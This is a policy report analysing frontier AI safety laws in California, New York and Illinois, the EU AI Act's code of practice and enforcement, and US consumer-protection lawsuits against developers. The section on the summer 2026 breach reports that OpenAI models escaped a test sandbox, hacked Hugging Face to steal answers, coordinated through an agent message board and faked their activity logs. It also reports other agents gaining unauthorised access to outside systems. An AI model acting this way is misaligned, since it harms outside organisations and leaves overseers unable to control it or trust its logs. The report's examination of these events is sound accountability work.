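|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Usual deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

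GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently designed as a set, in which California's requires transparency, New York's creates an oversight office and Illinois's requires audits. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also introduced bills built on developers' published frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

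An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with its own framework. If the framework promises a month of outside testing, the auditor can ask for the contract and the results, and can document a breach that outsiders could not have seen. But if the framework only promises outside testing "where appropriate", the auditor may have nothing to report. The auditors that the White House accord calls for have the same limitation, but unlike the accord, Illinois law will make it illegal for a developer to refuse an audit.

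### The breach that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

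The models were running as many agents, copies that work on a task with little supervision. Pho reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving notes for each other, and that 700 joined the attack. Even so, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

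The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. It must do so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

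The breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each of the conditions for that kind. All three state laws use the same definition, so the analysis also holds for New York and Illinois.

In July, they found it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The evidence for deception became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a report on the incident which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had testified more than two weeks before the report was published.

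The condition about evaluations is arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit cyberattacks on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. There is some case for the opposite view, because the law lists three routes to catastrophe and these models took two of them: a cyberattack without human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. But the risk must also be of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and stealing test answers doesn't obviously show a risk that large.

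A developer must report an incident only if every condition holds, and the developer has most of the evidence about whether they do. Arnold and Llerena object that states want incident reports to find out whether an event reveals a new danger, yet the duty to report begins only once the danger is apparent. They would require developers to report any unexpected event that reveals advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or a failure of security, and would let officials demand further details.

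Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. It has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, and it would have stayed confidential. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures told the public far more, but on the company's terms. Pho writes that METR and Redwood had to confine their inquiry to 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A statutory auditor would need the right to set the scope of its own work.

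Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 didn't cover those events either. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach, but he is defending his own bill, and nobody knows how the state would have applied it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major developer to request changes to the law. The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and no amendment appears to have followed.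 In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed fuller incident reporting among the things California needed. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may make the advice easier to act on.

### Has anyone paid a penalty?

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the other two laws are not yet in force. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

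Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach that could test the law. He could bring a case even if OpenAI had no duty to report the event, because a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a separate violation. OpenAI must have a framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Bonta could compare what the company wrote on that subject with what its staff did between May and July.

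In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI disputed this, saying that the relevant wording in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was ambiguous and that its safety report on the model had clarified what it meant. Any company that writes its own rules can try this defence. No court has yet ruled on the wording of a safety framework.

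### Will developers promise less?

A lawyer reviewing a safety framework for a company covered by SB 53 has good reason to delete anything specific. A commitment to give outside experts four weeks with every new model creates a possible violation at each release, so the lawyer might replace it with "We involve outside experts where appropriate," which carries almost no such risk. The law could therefore lead to enforceable frameworks that contain less than the voluntary ones they replaced.

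Developers can avoid that choice by writing two documents. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, which predates these laws, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the newer one as expressly designed to align with the three state laws. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California therefore probably could never have enforced the promise to pause training that Anthropic dropped two months later.

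Nobody has tested in court whether OpenAI can keep its Preparedness Framework outside SB 53 by publishing a separate framework to comply with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which it defines by function as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could argue that publishing a second document with a more official title doesn't exempt the first. OpenAI could reply that the statute refers to one framework, the one the company published to comply.

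The ban on false statements is harder to avoid because it covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claims in a voluntary policy to run tests it doesn't run could face a penalty. But the ban doesn't stop a developer from sincerely announcing a plan and later abandoning it.

There is little evidence so far that the laws have led developers to promise less. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing successive versions of the statutory and voluntary documents. SB 53 makes this easier because a developer that weakens its statutory framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

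The ten required subjects also prevent a company from leaving out a topic, but the company can still write nothing of substance about it. The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act has the same weakness. A regulator with the power to reject thin frameworks and the expertise to judge them would solve this. *Trust but Verify* treats the proper level of detail as a choice that California still has to make.

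### The fine against the gain

A $1 million fine is probably enough to enforce the duty to publish a framework. Anyone can check whether the framework is on a company's website, so a breach would almost certainly be noticed, and the company gains little by withholding the document. The fine is less likely to be enough to enforce the duty to follow the framework, because outsiders rarely see a breach and the company can gain a lot from one.

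The smallest company that SB 53 treats as large earns just over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Suppose that by skipping a promised test it can release a model two weeks early, and that the new model raises its sales by 5% during those weeks. The gain is

$500 million × 14/365 × 0.05 ≈ $0.96 million.

Under the inequality in the first section, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must exceed this gain. With a $1 million fine, the chance must be above 96%. At a 25% chance, the fine must exceed $3.8 million, more than any of the three states can impose for one violation.

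For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same two weeks are worth about $38 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter that developer, even if the state caught every breach. For fines to exceed $38 million, prosecutors would have to prove 39 violations and win the maximum for each, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether ten skipped tests are ten violations or one. From 2028, the same conduct could break all three laws, but the combined maximum for a first violation would be only $5 million.

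The 5% figure is an assumption, and revenue is not profit, so the real gain could be smaller. It could also be much larger if the early release won customers who stayed. The calculation leaves out the harm to a company's reputation from a lawsuit by the attorney general, which might matter more than the fine to a company preparing to go public. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii instead sees going public as a reason to doubt that companies will prioritize safety. He asked the Senate whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their value to shareholders.

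The penalties are civil fines with fixed caps, so they also don't scale with the harm. Under SB 53, a developer would be fined at most $1 million per violation, even for an incident that caused $1 billion in damage. Anything beyond the fines would have to come from lawsuits by people seeking compensation for their losses.

### Congress and the state laws

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws without a federal one to replace them. Republicans in Congress attached a ban on such laws to a larger bill in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn House Republicans considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill, then dropped the idea, according to DC Journal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order under which states could lose federal funds over their AI laws. Schatz and other Democratic senators have introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to block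 the order, Maui Now reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stayed in force.

Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

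Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good. The timing supports his concern, since Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and a three-year freeze passed in 2027 could stop them before the first one. Whether this would hurt the public depends on how strict the federal audits would be.

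Senators worked on their own version in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The negotiations had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

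On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set binding technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and a single objection defeats such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

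Cruz argued that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and an end to what he called a patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The state laws lack an outside body that decides how good a developer's precautions must be, and Warner's board would have filled that role. A July draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defined a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks, not by the computation used to train it. This definition would cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a developer might have to test a model before it knew whether the law applied.

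Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Apart from Warner's bill, the main candidates are the Great American AI Act and a bill on catastrophic risk that Cruz has been writing with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants mandatory testing before release, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have been pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Any of these bills would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

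The lawmakers behind the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, have not waited for Congress. In September they asked the leading companies to agree among themselves to slow development until safety research caught up, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Their laws cannot require this, because a developer that has published and followed its framework may develop AI as fast as the framework allows.

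SB 53 could also let California enforce a federal standard. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least as strict as California's, even if that standard is a guidance document that no federal agency has the power to enforce. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard but fails to do so violates California law.

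## The European Union's code of practice and the fines behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, and developers that sign it can withdraw later. But any developer that sells its models in Europe must comply with the AI Act, the 2024 law behind the code, whether or not it signs. The code describes one way to meet duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to meet those duties.

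### The duties in the Act

The Act applies to "providers", the companies that put a model on the European market. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers have further duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the European market.

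As the European Commission explains in its guidance on the code, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed that:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU has no revenue test. The think tank CSIS notes that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission without delay of any model above the threshold, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

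Article 55, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, gives these providers four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
3. Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
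4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are binding but imprecise. A company accused of inadequate security could find an expert to call its security adequate, much as companies could always find an accountant to call their books "true and fair". The code supplies most of the missing precision.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

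### What a signature is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. A provider that signs can therefore show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the code, and the Commission focuses on checking that adherence. Signing creates no new duties. Under the code's terms, as republished by the Future of Life Institute, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

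A provider that doesn't sign the code must tell the AI Office what it has done instead and explain why that satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the code, so a company that rejects the code may still have to measure itself against it. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the company works. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the final text left such companies with important questions unanswered.

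Following a harmonised standard would give a provider more protection than following the code. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity". For example, if the Commission accuses a provider of poor testing but the provider has followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission must start by assuming that the provider met its duty and then prove otherwise. A provider that has only followed the code has a recognised form of evidence but doesn't get this presumption. The Act lets providers rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published.

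| | Signatory | Provider that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Any provider in the EU market | The same |
| **What do they owe?** | The Act's duties, which the code describes in detail | The Act's duties, by a method the provider must justify |
| **Who can detect a breach?** | The AI Office, mainly by checking the code's reports; also staff and business customers | The same, with more requests for information |
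| **Who decides?** | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | The same |
| **What follows?** | Corrective orders and fines | The same |

A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but its duties under the Act remain. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause training because no law required the company to keep it. If it withdrew from the code, it would still have to show in some other way that it had controlled its models' risks.

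### How the experts wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the AI Office, led the drafting from July 2024. More than 1,400 people took part, from industry, universities, civil society, copyright holders and member states. They sent over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. The experts published three drafts and then the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

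The safety and security chapter went from sixteen commitments in the third draft to ten in the final version, partly because the experts merged some of them. The first draft's list of risks included large-scale discrimination, but the final code names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch non-profit, objected that safety practice tends to neglect rights or treat them as a purely technical matter.

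A signatory must first write a safety framework and give the AI Office access to it. For each model, it must then identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and put safeguards in place. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company must record all of this in a "model report" and give it to the Office by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report.

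Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so the code covers events that the American state laws do not.

Companies still choose how much risk to accept. They must set and justify their own criteria, and may proceed with a model only if it meets them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that existing frameworks worked better for managing a company's own risk than for outside accountability, because vague wording limited what a regulator could verify. The code gives the Office grounds to ask for better frameworks, but its officials must be able to recognise when a company has chosen criteria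 because they are convenient rather than sound.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, the French developer Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

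xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but regarded the copyright rules as overreach, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". PPC Land reports that the company objected to legal uncertainties and to measures it thought went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later, Meta's chief executive drafted the White House accord, which also calls for internal controls but has no regulator to enforce it and no fines.

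### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The AI Office has sole authority over the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Office is part of the Commission, which takes the formal decisions. The table shows how the Commission had used its powers by 6 December 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Known use |
|---|---|---|
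| Request information | Demand documents and answers from a provider | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches by October |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
| Order corrective measures | Make a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Impose interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an emergency, before a full investigation | None announced |
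| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a corrective order, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes much further than the voluntary access that the British and American institutes have. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had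 with a provider in the previous year.

The Act also lets the Commission turn a promise directly into an enforceable duty. During talks with the Office, a provider may offer to take measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. If the provider doesn't keep the commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail. Before August 2026, these dialogues were its strongest tool. The privacy association IAPP reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model that year, while Anthropic faced pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas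 Regnier said the Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect.

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, just before that date. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations, and by 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

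The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Recipients whose models posed systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Office had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

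OpenAI filed a report in September about the hijacking of a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the first serious incident report since enforcement began. The Commission announced no action in response but said it was still in close contact with the company.

By mid-October the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's breaches. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and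 Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the summer's breaches, which happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could respond that the breaches may show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

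The wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if all development activity were exempt. But its duties fall on providers of models, and a company may not be the provider of a model it has never put on the market. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it was already on sale in Europe when OpenAI ran the test, the exemption would be harder to invoke. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case could take years.

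### Forty specialists

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported days later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 new staff join the evaluation unit, it will have 74 people, a little under half the recommended number.

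According to a European Commission page, the AI Office also gets help from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can alert it to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. The Office has opened a complaint form, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, barely changed the powers described here. It postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official text that includes the amendments, still has the 3% ceiling. But the Omnibus may stretch the Office's staff further, because it added to the Office's work on models by giving it more responsibility for AI systems. The Office now supervises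 systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### A missing report, step by step

Suppose a signatory with annual revenue of $20 billion starts selling a new model in Europe on 1 March 2027. Its model report is due that day. Sending an interim report could extend the deadline for the full report to 22 March, but the company sends neither.

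1. The AI Office notices. It needs no inspector or informant, because the release is public and the report hasn't arrived.
2. Officials call the company. If the report is merely late, the company sends it and the matter probably ends there.
3. If the company stalls, the Office formally demands its risk assessment and test results by a set date. The Commission can fine it for a misleading answer even if the model turns out to be safe.
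4. The Commission can demand access to the model and have experts test it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can take the model off the market while it investigates.
5. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages.
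6. The Commission decides on a fine of up to $600 million. The company can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission cannot fine the company solely for breaking the code. It has to find a breach of the Act, and the company could argue that it assessed the risks properly and only failed to send the report. Without the report, however, the company loses its agreed way of showing compliance and must find another way to prove that it did the assessment. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

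The ceiling is high enough to change the calculation in the previous section, where releasing a model two weeks early was worth about $38 million to a developer of this size. Against a $600 million fine, the chance of a penalty needs to exceed only

38 ÷ 600 ≈ 6.3%.

In California, it would take 39 maximum fines to outweigh the same gain. But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a missing document. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine would have to exceed 63% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The maximum also depends on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales have doubled since then has twice as much to gain from an early release but faces the same maximum fine.

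The procedure has no overall deadline, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The model could be long obsolete by then. An order to restrict or withdraw it could matter more than the fine, if the Commission were willing to issue one while the model was still in use.

### Does the code weaken the law?

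The companies that will have to follow the code helped to shape it, and the Commission treats a company that follows it as probably compliant. If the code requires less than a strict reading of Article 55 would, signatories may in practice never have to do more. The Office is supposed to review the code at least every two years, but signatories must agree to any new version, so officials who want stricter terms have to consider which companies might withdraw.

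Meta made the opposite complaint, that the code demands more than the Act does. This is some evidence that the drafters didn't simply give industry what it wanted, although most of Meta's largest rivals signed the code.

The code lets a few dozen officials ask why a named document didn't arrive on a known date, instead of arguing with each developer about what "adequate" security or an up-to-date evaluation means. It is also closer to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation than the American state laws are, since public authorities approved the common requirements and can question each company's framework, though the framework doesn't need their approval in advance. The code probably makes the law more workable by setting deadlines and requiring documents, but may weaken it by letting companies decide what risk is acceptable. The first enforcement cases may not settle this, because they could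 depend on the Act's exemption for research.

### Effects outside Europe

Europe's data protection law changed what companies did elsewhere because it made them rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and they then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. The AI Act may have less influence outside Europe if companies prepare the extra paperwork for Europe alone. But Schwab and colleagues report an argument that the most advanced models may be an exception if Europe specifies its requirements early enough to affect how companies build them.

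The security measures a developer adopts to satisfy European regulators protect its model weights from theft everywhere. But the developer sends its model report to the AI Office, so people outside the EU may see only a summary.

Nobody has yet shown that the code changed how a developer trains or tests its models. CSIS finds that European and American rules increasingly require the same things, including a published safety framework, risk assessments and safeguards. Legislators may have copied each other, or they may all have started from what the companies were already doing. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) also places the code within a wider set of international efforts on AI safety.

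Leicht, the analyst who doubts that other countries can bind American developers, argues that the Act has faltered because of repeated delays and that enforcing it against those developers is politically fragile. The delays mostly concern the rules on high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. His political point is stronger, since the Commission has yet to open formal proceedings against any developer and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI.

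## When a public promise can be taken to court

American courts can hold developers to their public statements under older laws that don't mention AI, whereas the European Commission's power to fine developers comes from an EU law about AI models. A developer that advertises independent testing but doesn't do it may have deceived its customers or investors. If somebody is hurt, the missing tests may also help to prove that the developer was careless.

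Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see. If a judge lets a case go ahead, the plaintiff can demand internal emails and test records and question staff under oath.

| | Deception | Unfair business practices (California) | Misleading investors | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Companies that sell to consumers | Businesses operating in the state | Companies that issue securities, and their executives | Anyone who owes others a duty of care |
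| **What do they owe?** | No misleading claims that matter to customers | No unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | No false statements or half-truths that matter to investors | Reasonable care |
| **Who can detect a breach?** | Agencies that can demand documents; customers | Prosecutors, competitors, non-profits | Investors, usually after bad news | Injured people, after the harm |
| **Who decides?** | Courts, or an agency subject to them | Courts | Courts | Courts, often with a jury |
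| **What follows?** | Orders, refunds, sometimes fines | Injunctions and repayment; fines if a prosecutor sues | Damages to investors; fines if the regulator sues | Damages to the injured |

### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and a first violation normally leads to an order to stop, without a fine.

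Such an order can turn a promise into a legal duty, with a heavy penalty for breaking it. Facebook had told users that they could keep their information private, and in 2011 the FTC alleged that the company had repeatedly made it public. Facebook settled by accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

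The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). These demands do not accuse either company of wrongdoing. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

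State attorneys general can act without the FTC because every state has its own consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a state test for deception that closely follows the FTC's. The maximum fine is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

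Most of the ten counts concern what ChatGPT does to its users, especially children. But the Florida Attorney General also describes two safety promises that OpenAI allegedly broke:

- **Computing power:** OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on "superalignment", the problem of keeping very capable AI from turning against people. The state alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, and quotes a researcher who said most of it was on the oldest machines.
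- **Testing:** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk models. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and tested the model for one week instead of months. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

These allegations come largely from press reports and former employees, and no court has ruled on them.

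The computing pledge shows how much can depend on wording. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a research team over the next four years. It dissolved the team the following May. The company could argue that the four years had not run out and that it never promised any particular chips. The state's list of deceptive statements omits the pledge but includes assurances that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested. Few people would have chosen a chatbot because of a research team's share of computing power, so the pledge may be more useful as evidence that OpenAI's general talk of safety was insincere.

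Each fine in Florida is small, but the fines could add up. In the earlier example, a large developer gained about $38 million by skipping a test, so Florida would need 3,800 violations to outweigh that gain. OpenAI has millions of users in the state, according to the complaint. The count could easily pass 3,800 if a court treated each misled user as a violation, but it might not if the court counted each advertisement instead.

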